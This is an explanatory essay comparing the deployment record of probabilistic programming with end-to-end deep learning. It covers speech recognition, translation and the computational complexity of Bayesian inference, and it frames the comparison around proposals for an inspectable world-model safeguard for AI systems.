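# The Deployment Record of Probabilistic Programming Compared with End-to-End Deep Learning

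## What is being compared, and what counts as a deployment

Probabilistic programming is a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. The programmer writes code that describes how some data could have arisen, including any chance events, and separate software works backwards from the actual data to the causes that probably produced them. In deep learning, engineers tune a neural network, which is a very large adjustable function, on examples until it turns inputs into the right outputs, without writing down how the inputs arose.

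The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to read a Captcha, the distorted string of letters that websites use to keep out bots. The deep learning way is to collect a very large number of Captchas, label them by hand and train a network to go from image to text. The probabilistic way is to write a program that draws Captchas in the same style, then infer which strings would have made it draw a particular image. The result is a probability for each possible string. For one badly smudged image, the probability was split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY", which is about what a person would have concluded.

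The comparison matters for AI safety because some researchers want to put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world. Before an action takes effect, the gatekeeper would check it against a world model, which predicts what the action would do. These researchers want the world model to be inspectable, with parts whose stated meanings a person can read, test and change one at a time. But people will only adopt such a safeguard if it works about as well as the alternative at a cost they accept. The obvious evidence on whether it can is the history of readable models in ordinary commercial and scientific use. If engineers kept dropping these models as soon as a neural network did better, that is a problem for the safety proposals. If engineers kept using them for certain jobs, it matters which jobs and why.

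### Definitions

An explicit generative model is a stated probability model of how hidden causes produce the observed data. It has two ingredients. The prior, p(x), gives the probability of each possible hidden cause x before any data come in, and the likelihood, p(y | x), gives the probability of the data y if x is the true cause. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over hidden causes given the data. Statisticians use "inference" to mean computing this distribution. The denominator p(y) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model as a whole, and is useful for comparing models.

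A probabilistic program is an explicit generative model written as code. Van de Meent and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of it as an ordinary program with two added commands, one that draws a random value and one that conditions on an observation. Nearly every programming language can draw random numbers, so probabilistic languages differ mainly in having conditioning and an inference engine to carry it out. How conditioning should work is still disputed. Stan, PyMC, Pyro and Gen, four of the main languages, weight each run of a program by the probability density of the observed value. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) argues that this can produce ill-defined programs and answers that conflict with statistical theory.

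End-to-end deep learning means training one neural network from raw input to final output, with no hand-written model in between. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the difference between this and generative modeling as one of direction. One can think of a photograph as the result of choosing an object, building it in three dimensions and projecting it onto a grid of pixels. A generative model follows that order and needs Bayes' rule to infer the object from the pixels, while a network that labels photographs maps pixels directly to labels.

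### Two alarms and a power glitch

Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.01. Each of two alarms rings with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there is none. Both alarms are ringing. In a generic probabilistic language the model takes four lines:

```
fault = sample(Bernoulli(0.01))
p = 0.9 if fault else 0.05
observe(alarm_1 rings, Bernoulli(p))
observe(alarm_2 rings, Bernoulli(p))
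```

Bernoulli(0.01) is true one time in a hundred on average. This inference can be done by hand. The probability that there is a fault and both alarms ring is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The probability that there is no fault and both alarms ring is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002475. The posterior probability of a fault is 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.002475), or about 0.77, so a sensible operator would shut the machine down.

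Now suppose the author forgot something. Both alarms share a power supply, and with probability 0.02 a glitch in it sets off both of them, fault or no fault. The repair is one line, inserted after the second:

```
if sample(Bernoulli(0.02)): p = 1.0    # power glitch
```

With a fault, both alarms now ring with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.81 = 0.8138. Without a fault, they both ring with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245, about nine times the earlier figure. The posterior probability of a fault becomes 0.008138 / (0.008138 + 0.022226), or about 0.27. With the same data and the same arithmetic, a fault has gone from likely to unlikely.

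Because the program can be read, an electrician who had never studied statistics could have found the mistake by asking why its four lines treat the alarms as independent when they share one supply. But nothing in the calculation showed that the model was wrong. The figure of 0.77 was the exact posterior of a model that did not describe the machine. Statisticians call this misspecification, because no choice of numbers in the four-line program can reproduce two alarms that ring together for a shared reason other than a fault. A maintenance log would have revealed the mistake, if anyone had kept one, since the short program predicts about 106 double alarms in 10,000 checks and the corrected one predicts about 304.

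A network would have avoided the error without anybody knowing about the power supply. If it were trained on 10,000 checks of the real machine, each labelled for whether there was a fault, about 81 of its 304 double alarms would be labelled "fault", so it would learn an answer near 0.27. Kingma and Welling note that generative models rest on stronger assumptions, and that when those are wrong, as they nearly always are to some degree, a model trained only to predict the label will usually make fewer errors, provided it has plenty of data. They add that a model of the causes carries over better to new circumstances than a set of correlations does. If the electrician fixes the power supply, the program's author deletes a line and the answer goes back to 0.77, while the network keeps giving 0.27 until somebody retrains it on new labelled checks.

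### Three ways to approximate a posterior

The alarm problem has only four combinations of fault and glitch to add up. Thirty yes-or-no causes have more than a billion combinations, so inference has to be approximate for most larger models.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a long random walk through the possible values of the hidden quantities, designed to visit each value in proportion to its posterior probability. *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) explains that the distribution of visited values converges to the true posterior under fairly general conditions, though convergence can be slow.

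In variational inference, the programmer picks a family of simpler distributions, and an optimiser searches it for the member closest to the posterior. According to *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel, 2018), this tends to be faster than sampling and better suited to large data sets, but the approximation can only be as accurate as the chosen family allows.

Amortised inference does most of its computation in advance. A computer runs the model forwards many times, and a neural network trains on the resulting pairs of causes and data. The trained network can then output an approximate posterior for new data almost immediately. This approximation can still differ systematically from the true posterior, a problem that *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) aims to reduce.

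### Hard cases

The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a moving object, such as an aircraft, from noisy measurements. It is based on an explicit generative model in which the object's next position and speed are a linear function of the present ones plus bell-curve noise, and each measurement is a linear function of the position and speed at that time plus more noise. The posterior for this model has an exact formula, and engineers usually implement that formula. The model can also be written as a probabilistic program, and *Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) includes such a program. So a Kalman filter in a navigation system is a deployed explicit model, but it isn't evidence that probabilistic programming languages are useful.

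A variational autoencoder is harder to classify. Kingma and Welling describe it as two coupled networks. The decoder turns a few hidden numbers into data such as an image, and the encoder performs amortised inference in the other direction. It qualifies in form as a probabilistic program, since it has a prior and a likelihood, and *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* gives code for one in both Edward and Pyro. But the hidden numbers have no stated meaning, and everything of interest about how they produce an image is in the decoder's trained weights. According to the same paper, a probabilistic model can explain its predictions when its components correspond to concepts in the real domain. The components of a plain variational autoencoder don't, so for anyone who wants a model that people can read, it belongs with the networks.

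A simulator of particle collisions states its causes in great detail, so it is explicit by the definition above. Specialists nevertheless call it an "implicit" model, because nobody can compute the probability it gives to a particular observation. That probability is a sum over every possible run of the program, and a simulated detector can involve billions of random steps (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019, *The frontier of simulation-based inference*). Cranmer and colleagues count any program with random draws as a probabilistic program if people interpret it as a statistical model. Van de Meent and colleagues also require conditioning. Their stricter definition is better for judging deployments, because otherwise every industrial simulation that uses randomness would count.

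Amortised inference has made such simulators much more useful, since it only has to run them forwards. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that it works even when nobody can see the simulator's internals, but also that a mismatch between simulation and reality can severely affect the results. The damage can be worse than in the alarm example. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, points out that MCMC, if it converges, at least returns the posterior of the model as written, however wrong that model may be. A trained network given data unlike its simulations may return something that is not the posterior of any model, so a person who has read every line of the simulator may still not know what the answer means.

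A language model is nearly the opposite of a physics simulator. It calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of each piece given the pieces before it, so a computer can find the exact probability of any sentence under the model. But it includes no stated account of why people write what they write. It is a generative model in the statistical sense, though not an explicit one, and it counts as end-to-end deep learning.

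### Automatic and hand-coded inference

The Kalman filter is an example of an older practice, in which people write an explicit model and then write inference code for that model alone. In a general-purpose probabilistic programming language, the user writes only the model, and the inference engine works for any model the language can express. Many accounts of probabilistic programming overlook this distinction. Van de Meent and colleagues recall that the older practice was painful in Bayesian statistics because each change to the model could require implementing a new algorithm. *Nonlinear System Identification* adds that the resulting code often cannot be reused for the next model.

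Many of the successes that people cite for probabilistic programming are of the hand-coded kind. One example is the software that helps monitor the nuclear test ban treaty by picking out earthquakes and explosions from seismic signals. *ModelWizard* (2016) repeats the well-known claim that a model for this task with some 28,000 lines of C code was rewritten in 25 lines of BLOG, a probabilistic language, with similar accuracy. Yet Russell, whose group developed both BLOG and the monitoring model, NET-VISA, states that NET-VISA "uses a special-purpose inference algorithm". The 25 lines presumably cover only the model, not the code that makes it fast enough to run. Russell adds that generic inference "remains too slow" for most real applications, though a letter in Communications of the ACM disputed this. NET-VISA is therefore good evidence that explicit models can succeed in serious applications,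 but much weaker evidence that someone who writes 25 lines of BLOG will get a usable answer.

Microsoft's Infer.NET framework is a deployed example of the automatic kind. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) reports its use in real systems that need very fast answers from large amounts of data, including skill rating. In exchange for this speed, Infer.NET supports only certain operations and gives a separate distribution for each hidden quantity, not a joint distribution over all of them.

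In practice the two kinds overlap. Some languages, including Gen and Pyro, let users customise the inference for a particular task. Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues observe in *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages* that even when the engine is fully automatic, experts may have to read a program with the inference algorithm in mind to work out why it failed. The difference matters for a safety plan in which people constantly revise the world model, because inference has to keep up with the revisions and cannot depend on a specialist spending months on each new version.

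### Tests for a deployment

A case counts as a deployment if the model runs unattended inside a working system, or if people use its output to make real decisions. *Deployable Probabilistic Programming* (Tolpin, 2019) separates these two uses. In one, an analyst explores data with a probabilistic program and passes on the results. In the other, the program is part of a production system that acts on its answers without an analyst checking each one first. The second use needs more reliable inference, because nobody is there to notice when it goes wrong. The Captcha readers were not used in either way, and Van de Meent and colleagues say the point was to show that general-purpose inference could solve such a model at all.

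It also matters what the system was compared with, since a weak baseline can make almost anything look good. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) audited research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some timed a fast, rough network against a slow, precise solver, when the solver could also have run faster at lower precision. Others used an inefficient solver.

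A figure from a system's own builders also deserves less weight than one from a customer or an outside evaluator. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of those results against stronger baselines, the conventional method outperformed the network in seven. The articles in this audit favoured networks, but developers of probabilistic languages have the same incentives to favour their own systems.

The last question is whether the system is still running. A system that worked well for three years until a neural network replaced it provides different evidence from one that is still in service, and retirements are announced much less often than launches.

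Tolpin's own system, Infergo, shows how demanding these questions are. Tolpin reported in 2019 that it was running in production and inferring "mission-critical algorithm parameters", which meets the requirement of use. But this is the developer's own report, and it does not establish whether anyone runs the system today. The published benchmarks compare Infergo with other probabilistic frameworks, so they do not show how a trained network would have done on the same job.

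No systematic census of deployed probabilistic programs appears to exist. In 2019 Tolpin counted 45 probabilistic languages on Wikipedia's list and noted that developers had presented 18 at the field's first conference the year before, half of them missing from the list. Tolpin contrasted this abundance with a "scarcity of success stories about production use". Blackwell and colleagues credit Stan, Infer.NET and the older language BUGS with many real-world uses, but give no count. Published results are also skewed towards successes. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared a learned solver with a standard one, and only four reported that the learned solver did worse. There is no reason to think that researchers who favour explicit models are keener to publish their failures, and companies have reasons not to disclose which systems they run or have switched off. A list of known deployments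 therefore can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

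## Speech recognition and translation: explicit models win, then lose, 1975 to 2020

Speech recognition offers the clearest record of the two approaches competing for the same job. An explicit generative model took over the field in the 1980s and ran in products that hundreds of millions of people used, before neural networks replaced it in stages. Machine translation followed much the same course. Speech researchers also agreed on a standard measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken.

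### The hidden Markov model

An early system of this kind was DRAGON, which James Baker described in his Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975). Its grammar specified which words could follow each word, and its dictionary broke each word into phones, the individual sounds of speech. Another table split some phones into parts, so that a "t" became a short pause followed by a puff of air. Baker merged the grammar, dictionary and table into one large network of states. In the model, every ten milliseconds the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to a connected one, and the microphone picks up a sound whose probability depends on the state.

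This is a hidden Markov model. The states are hidden because the system only receives the sound. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present one and not on anything earlier. In the generic language of the alarm example, a simple version takes four lines:

```
state = start
for t in 1..T:
    state = sample(next_state[state])
    observe(sound[t], sound_distribution[state])
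```

To recognise speech, the system looks for the most probable sentence given the sound. By Bayes' rule, that is the sentence that maximises

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The denominator, P(sound), drops out because it is the same for every candidate sentence. Engineers call this the noisy-channel formula because it treats the sound as a message garbled on its way to the listener. The first factor is the acoustic model and the second is the language model.

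Baker illustrated the idea with a language of only two sentences, "What did you see?" and "Where did you go?" Suppose a recording has a muffled first word and a clear last one. With invented numbers, the first sound has probability 0.6 if the word is "what" and 0.2 if it is "where", and the last sound has probability 0.01 if the word is "see" and 0.5 if it is "go". Choosing the best match for each word separately gives "What did you go?", but that sentence is not in the language, so its prior probability is zero. If the two real sentences are equally likely beforehand, they score 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The posterior probability of "Where did you go?" is therefore about 0.94, even though the first word sounds more like "what".

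### Why it beat the rule-based systems

In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started a five-year programme on speech understanding. Its targets included a 1,000-word vocabulary, connected speech from many speakers and a semantic error rate below 10% (Alspector and Dietterich, *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, 2020). One team at Carnegie Mellon built the Hearsay systems, which had a separate module for each kind of knowledge. In Hearsay-I, some modules proposed words, others rated them, and the search extended the highest-rated partial sentence. Baker objected that an unclear passage early on could lead such a search to extend the wrong partial sentence and never consider the right reading of a clearer passage later.

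DRAGON avoided this by considering every path through its network. That sounds hopeless, but the Markov assumption makes it cheap. If two paths reach the same state at the same moment, their futures are identical, so the system can discard the less probable one. For each state j at time t it needs only

best(t, j) = max over i of best(t−1, i) × P(j | i) × P(sound at t | i, j)

DRAGON used the Viterbi algorithm. Its largest network had 2,356 states for a vocabulary of 194 words, and most states had only two or three outgoing connections. The algorithm would take roughly two million steps to process a three-second recording, however noisy it was.

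Baker also separated knowledge from search. Facts about English went into the dictionary and grammars, and a single general procedure did the recognising. The same program handled five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, using new data for each. Probabilistic programming languages later separated model from inference in the same way for a far wider class of models.

DRAGON got only 49% of 102 utterances entirely right and identified 83% of the 578 words. Baker's timing formula implies about three minutes of computing for each second of speech on the largest network, although a colleague soon rewrote the program to run much faster. DRAGON's successor, Harpy, which according to Alspector and Dietterich combined DRAGON's approach with several ideas from Hearsay-I, beat DARPA's targets. But its training and test recordings came from the same five speakers, and the range of possible sentences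 was narrow.

The method spread slowly. Rabiner, who helped develop it at Bell Labs, recalls in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* that until the end of the 1970s hardly anyone outside Carnegie Mellon and IBM used it for speech. The early version could handle only a fixed set of discrete sounds. Bell Labs researchers helped extend it to continuous measurements in the 1980s, and by the early 1990s it was the preferred technology. Telephone systems built on it served hundreds of millions of people, often daily. Baker co-founded Dragon Systems, which, according to the Saras Institute, produced the first general-purpose commercial dictation system in 1997.

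These were deployments by any standard, though, as with the Kalman filter, engineers had written the inference code for one family of models.

### Networks move inside the model

Each state in a hidden Markov model needs a distribution over sounds. For decades engineers used a weighted sum of bell curves. Between about 2010 and 2012 they began to use deep networks instead. A network trained to label sounds gives the probability of a state given the sound, which is the wrong way round for the noisy-channel formula, so engineers divided by how common each state was:

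P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) call the result a hybrid in their survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* and note that it left the classical architecture unchanged. A person could still read the pronunciation dictionary and follow the sequence of states, but could no longer read the part that identified sounds. The survey credits deep learning with cutting word error rates by more than half over the decade, though that figure includes the effect of later changes.

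End-to-end models then removed the remaining structure. In Listen, Attend and Spell, a design from Google and Carnegie Mellon, one network turns the sound into a series of internal vectors, a second weights them by their relevance to the next piece of text, and a third outputs that piece. Together they compute P(words | sound) directly, piece by piece, without phones, a dictionary or a separate language model.

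### Google replaces its voice search system

Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared an improved version of this design with Google's production system. They trained it on 12,500 hours of voice search, or 15 million utterances, and tested it on about 14,800 more from Google's traffic. They made their changes one at a time:

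| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Network that spells letter by letter | 9.2% |
| + pieces of words in place of letters | 9.0% |
| + several attention mechanisms side by side | 8.0% |
| + synchronised training across machines | 7.7% |
| + practice on the network's own earlier guesses | 7.1% |
| + softened training targets, to curb overconfidence | 6.7% |
| + training on the expected number of word errors | 5.8% |
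| + rescoring by a separate language model | 5.6% |
| Google's production system | 6.7% |

On dictation, for which the network had no training data, its error rate was 4.1%, against 5.0% for the baseline. The network's own builders reported these figures, but the baseline was strong. It was a hybrid that used a modern neural network as its acoustic model, and Google was using it to serve customers. The comparison was therefore between a system that was already half neural and one that was almost entirely neural. The new network still relied on an 80-gigabyte language model for the last 0.2 points of its improvement, and the hybrid used one too. The new network also needed a whole utterance before it could produce any text, so it was unsuitable for a product that shows words as people speak.

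A different end-to-end design solved that problem. *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) described a network that transcribes speech as it arrives. *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model...* (Sainath, He and colleagues, 2020) added a second network to rescore the first one's best candidate transcripts. On voice search, the pair had an error rate of 6.1%, against 6.6% for the conventional server system, with about the same delay. The two networks took up 0.18 gigabytes, while the conventional system took up about 87, nearly all of it for language models and a pronunciation model covering 764,000 words.

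Google shipped a system of this type on its Pixel 4 phone in 2019. This is better evidence than a benchmark, because a company takes a risk when it replaces a working product. Google still used some explicit components. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that a separate component that favours words suited to the context was critical to accuracy on the Pixel 4. Sainath and colleagues used a conventional model to mark where the speech ended in each training recording, to teach the new network when a speaker had finished.

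### Translation

A noisy-channel system that translates French into English treats the French sentence as garbled English and looks for the English sentence that maximises P(French | English) × P(English). IBM researchers built word-by-word models on this principle around 1990. Phrase-based systems, which store a table of matching phrases with their probabilities, then produced better translations, according to the review *Machine Translation* (2019). Och and colleagues later recast the method to estimate P(English | French) directly, as a weighted combination of scores. So even before neural networks replaced them, these systems had stopped modelling how a French sentence is produced, although people could still read their phrase tables.

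Neural networks at first translated worse than phrase-based systems. On a public English-to-French test, one early network scored 31.5 on BLEU, an automatic measure of how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation, while a phrase-based system scored 37.0. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported a score of 38.95 for a single, much deeper network.

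Bilingual raters also compared the network with Google's phrase-based production system in six language directions. For each direction, they scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the network 5.428 and human translators 5.504. From English to Chinese, the scores were 4.035, 4.594 and 4.987.

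The network closed between 58% (English to Chinese) and 87% (English to Spanish) of the gap between the old system and the human translators. Wu and colleagues summarise this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, although nobody counted errors. The test sentences were short and out of context, and Wu and colleagues left harder and longer passages for later work. Still, the network beat the old system in all six directions, and Google had every reason to make that system good.

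The neural network's mistakes could be harder to notice. One benchmark sentence said that recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors. The phrase-based system translated this correctly, if a little stiffly, while the network produced fluent French saying that the events had attracted them. An engineer can look up which table entry caused a phrase-based system's error, but a network has no such entries.

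### What made the difference

The networks had far more training data than earlier ones. Google's translation data were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public sets, one of which already held 36 million sentence pairs. When data were scarce, explicit structure could compensate for much of the shortage. On a small set of newspaper text read aloud, *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) reports an error rate of 3.5% for the best system with a hidden Markov model. Deep Speech 2, an end-to-end system trained on 150 times as much speech, had an error rate of 3.6%.

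But this advantage was already shrinking. The same paper's end-to-end network matched the 3.5% without the extra speech. On a standard set of 300 hours of telephone conversations, Prabhavalkar and colleagues report word error rates of 5.4% for the best end-to-end system and 6.6% for the best hybrid. They still consider end-to-end models weak where recordings are scarce.

End-to-end training also optimises the whole system for the final goal. In the older systems, engineers trained the acoustic model and the language model separately and took pronunciations from a dictionary, so each part could do its own task well while the whole system still made more mistakes than necessary. Chiu and colleagues trained their network to minimise the expected number of word errors. Before this training, the network only matched the production system's word error rate of 6.7% (see table). Hidden Markov systems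 could use similar training, and the production system did, so the advantage of end-to-end training was one of degree.

Training a translation system directly on its evaluation metric can raise the score without raising human ratings. When Wu and colleagues trained their networks directly on BLEU, the combined score of eight networks rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this step out of the models they tested on production data. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, which is further from what users care about than word errors are in dictation.

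The explicit models also relied on false assumptions of independence. A basic hidden Markov model treats each ten milliseconds of sound as independent of the sound before it once the state is known. But the speaker's accent, the room and the microphone stay the same across these intervals, so the model counts some of the same evidence repeatedly and its probabilities become far too extreme. Engineers compensated by giving the language model extra weight, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

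It is harder to say how much these assumptions reduced accuracy. By 2017 the acoustic model in the losing system was a network with a memory of earlier sound, so it avoided the crudest form of the independence assumption. Neural models could also assume independence. Connectionist temporal classification, an early end-to-end method, treated its output at each moment as independent of its other outputs, given the sound. Later designs dropped this assumption, and the one that He and colleagues tested beat a conventional system that used connectionist temporal classification in several categories. None of these comparisons changed only the independence assumptions, so they don't isolate the effect of those assumptions.

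The pronunciation dictionary also made conventional systems rigid. It listed a few pronunciations for each word, fixed before training, that fitted some accents badly. Sainath and colleagues added speech from eight more countries to their network's training data, and its error rate on Indian English fell from 24.7% to 17.8%. The conventional system's rate was 23.9%. The network also made fewer errors than the conventional system on Australian, British and Nigerian speech, matched it on Kenyan and was slightly worse on South African. Without the added speech, the network had done worse on four of the six accents. The experiment did not include a conventional system trained on the same added speech, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping the dictionary.

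Removing the structure had costs as well. A separate language model can learn from text alone, of which there is far more than transcribed speech, and engineers can swap it for another when the subject changes from, say, cooking to law. An end-to-end network learns its language only from transcripts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe a repair that estimates the network's internal language model, subtracts it and adds a better one:

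score = log P(words | sound) − a log P_internal(words) + b log P_external(words)

The constants a and b are weights. The first two terms approximate P(sound | words), so this is again the noisy-channel formula, now using a network that was meant to make the formula unnecessary.

In 2026 the typical speech recogniser is an end-to-end network, and some large language models take audio directly. Translation systems use dedicated networks or general-purpose language models.

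### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) that researchers who build in their own knowledge of a subject do well at first, then plateau, and eventually lose to search and learning, which are general methods that use more computation. He bases this rule on speech recognition, chess, Go and computer vision. He reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more of it will eventually overtake those that depend on what experts have written down.

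Sutton counts hidden Markov models first as the general, statistical method that beat hand-built knowledge in the 1970s, and later as a method that lost to deep learning because deep learning relied even less on human knowledge. The later defeat fits his rule better than the earlier victory does, since DRAGON ran on a hand-written dictionary and grammars, and Harpy borrowed from the systems built on hand-coded knowledge. Both encoded human knowledge in a form that a general search could use. An end-to-end recogniser reached Google's phones more than forty years after Baker's thesis, and for most of that time a company that refused to build in any knowledge would have had no speech recogniser to sell.

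The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People design image networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, and they put knowledge into training sets through the labels. Brooks also objects that networks need vastly more examples than people do, that only very large companies can afford to train the biggest ones, and that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. These constraints have not held back the method so far, because companies responded by buying many more chips.

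The voice search experiment supports both Brooks and Sutton. People had to invent every step that cut the network's error rate from 9.2% to 5.8%, as Brooks would expect. But hardly any of those inventions were specific to speech. Chiu and colleagues took their attention mechanism from machine translation, and researchers had already used the softened targets on images. The new system worked without expert knowledge of phones and pronunciation, as Sutton would expect.

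A reader's comment under Brooks's post suggests that built-in knowledge lasts when it is encoded so that it "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". The rule that a cat is still a cat in the corner of the picture meets this standard because it excludes almost nothing true, but speech models assumed that successive sounds are independent, which they aren't when people actually talk.

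Which parts of a system researchers work to improve matters to anyone who wants models that people can inspect. A linguist can open a pronunciation dictionary, notice that it lacks the Nigerian pronunciation of a word, and add it. The choices that improved the network, such as how much to soften its training targets, involve no claims about English that a linguist could check.

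## Why general-purpose inference is expensive: results from 1990 onward

Baker's speech recogniser needed little computation because its search procedure only had to handle one family of models. A general-purpose inference engine has to handle every model its language can express. Mathematicians have proved limits on how fast such an engine can be, and programmers have run into others in practice. Neural networks avoid some of these delays and add others, but mostly during training, when a company can wait.

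### Hard puzzles as two-line programs

The logic puzzle 3-SAT has n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause specifies values for three of the variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. The question is whether any assignment satisfies every clause. As a probabilistic program, the puzzle takes two lines:

```
x = [sample(Bernoulli(0.5)) for i in 1..n]
observe(x satisfies every clause)
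```

The marginal likelihood of this program is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. It is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an engine that could compute it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. That would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

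Exact inference is NP-hard. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) credits Cooper with the first proof, in 1990, which concerned Bayesian networks. These are explicit generative models drawn as diagrams, with an arrow to each variable from every variable it directly depends on.

Settling for a rough answer does not help in the worst case. Suppose the program's second line becomes:

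```
cheat = sample(Bernoulli(1 / 4^n))
observe(cheat or x satisfies every clause)
```

If the puzzle has a solution, random guessing finds one with probability at least 1/2^n. That is far more than the 1/4^n chance of cheating, so the posterior probability of cheating is close to 0. If there is no solution, only cheating can explain the observation, so the posterior probability is 1. Even an estimate of this probability that was off by 0.4 would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximation to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) cites another proof, published by Roth in 1996, that approximation is hard.

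These proofs show that no inference engine can be fast on every program unless P equals NP, but they imply little about any particular useful program. A neural network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given size, so it cannot solve every hard puzzle either. But nobody expects an exact posterior from a network. Engineers judge it by how often it is right on typical inputs, and a bad guess on a contrived input matters little to them. Finding the best possible weights is also NP-hard in the worst case, but this hardly matters in practice because engineers only need weights that work well.

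### Treewidth

The standard exact method, variable elimination, removes the hidden variables one at a time. To remove a variable, the computer builds a table covering it and everything directly linked to it, then adds up the entries over the variable's possible values. The variables that remain in the table become linked to one another, so later tables can get bigger, depending on the order of removal. If the largest table in the best order covers k + 1 variables, the model has treewidth k. With n yes-or-no variables, the tables in that order have at most about n × 2^(k+1) entries in total.

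| Model with yes-or-no variables | Variables | Treewidth | Table entries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 30 × 30 grid | 900 | 30 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 100 | 3 × 10^34 |

Baker could search every path through a hidden Markov model in 1975 because the model is a chain. Exact inference is easier on the thousand-variable chain in the table than on the hundred-variable grid. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends checking a model's treewidth before resorting to approximation, because treewidth limits exact methods, rather than the number of variables.

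Models without a simple structure tend to have high treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that if the links are random and outnumber the variables by more than a certain constant factor, the treewidth almost surely grows in proportion to the number of variables. Finding the best order in which to remove variables is also NP-hard. *Tensor Contraction with ZX Calculus, a Graph-Theoretic Approach* (2026) tries to rewrite the network into an equivalent one with lower treewidth. On 441 random diagrams of a kind that physicists use for quantum computations, this lowered the average treewidth of 5.56 by 1.62, which cuts the work to about a third. A reduction of that size would still leave exact inference on the 100 × 100 grid impractical.

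Kwisthout and colleagues report that people who build Bayesian networks commonly keep treewidth down by giving each variable only a few direct causes. The model may then leave out influences that its author knows are real.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Low treewidth is enough to make inference fast. Kwisthout and colleagues argued that it is also necessary, in the sense that no algorithm can be fast on arbitrary networks of high treewidth. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

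In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, which counts the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle in a time of about

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C, ignoring smaller factors. The exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, however small. The theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues is still valid as an "if–then" statement, but its "if" is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think that low treewidth is necessary.

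Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already proved that, even for yes-or-no variables, no family of networks whose treewidth grows without limit allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. Their proof assumed something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, together with a conjecture about grids inside graphs that Chekuri and Chuzhoy later proved. They did not need the conjecture for networks that can be drawn on a page without crossing links. This bound is weaker than the one that no longer stands, because running time can grow faster than any polynomial and still be far from exponential.

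Some of the lost lower bounds can be largely recovered under other assumptions. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a different standard assumption to derive nearly the old exponential dependence on treewidth for several graph problems, but not for inference in Bayesian networks. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many other lower bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms do not refute.

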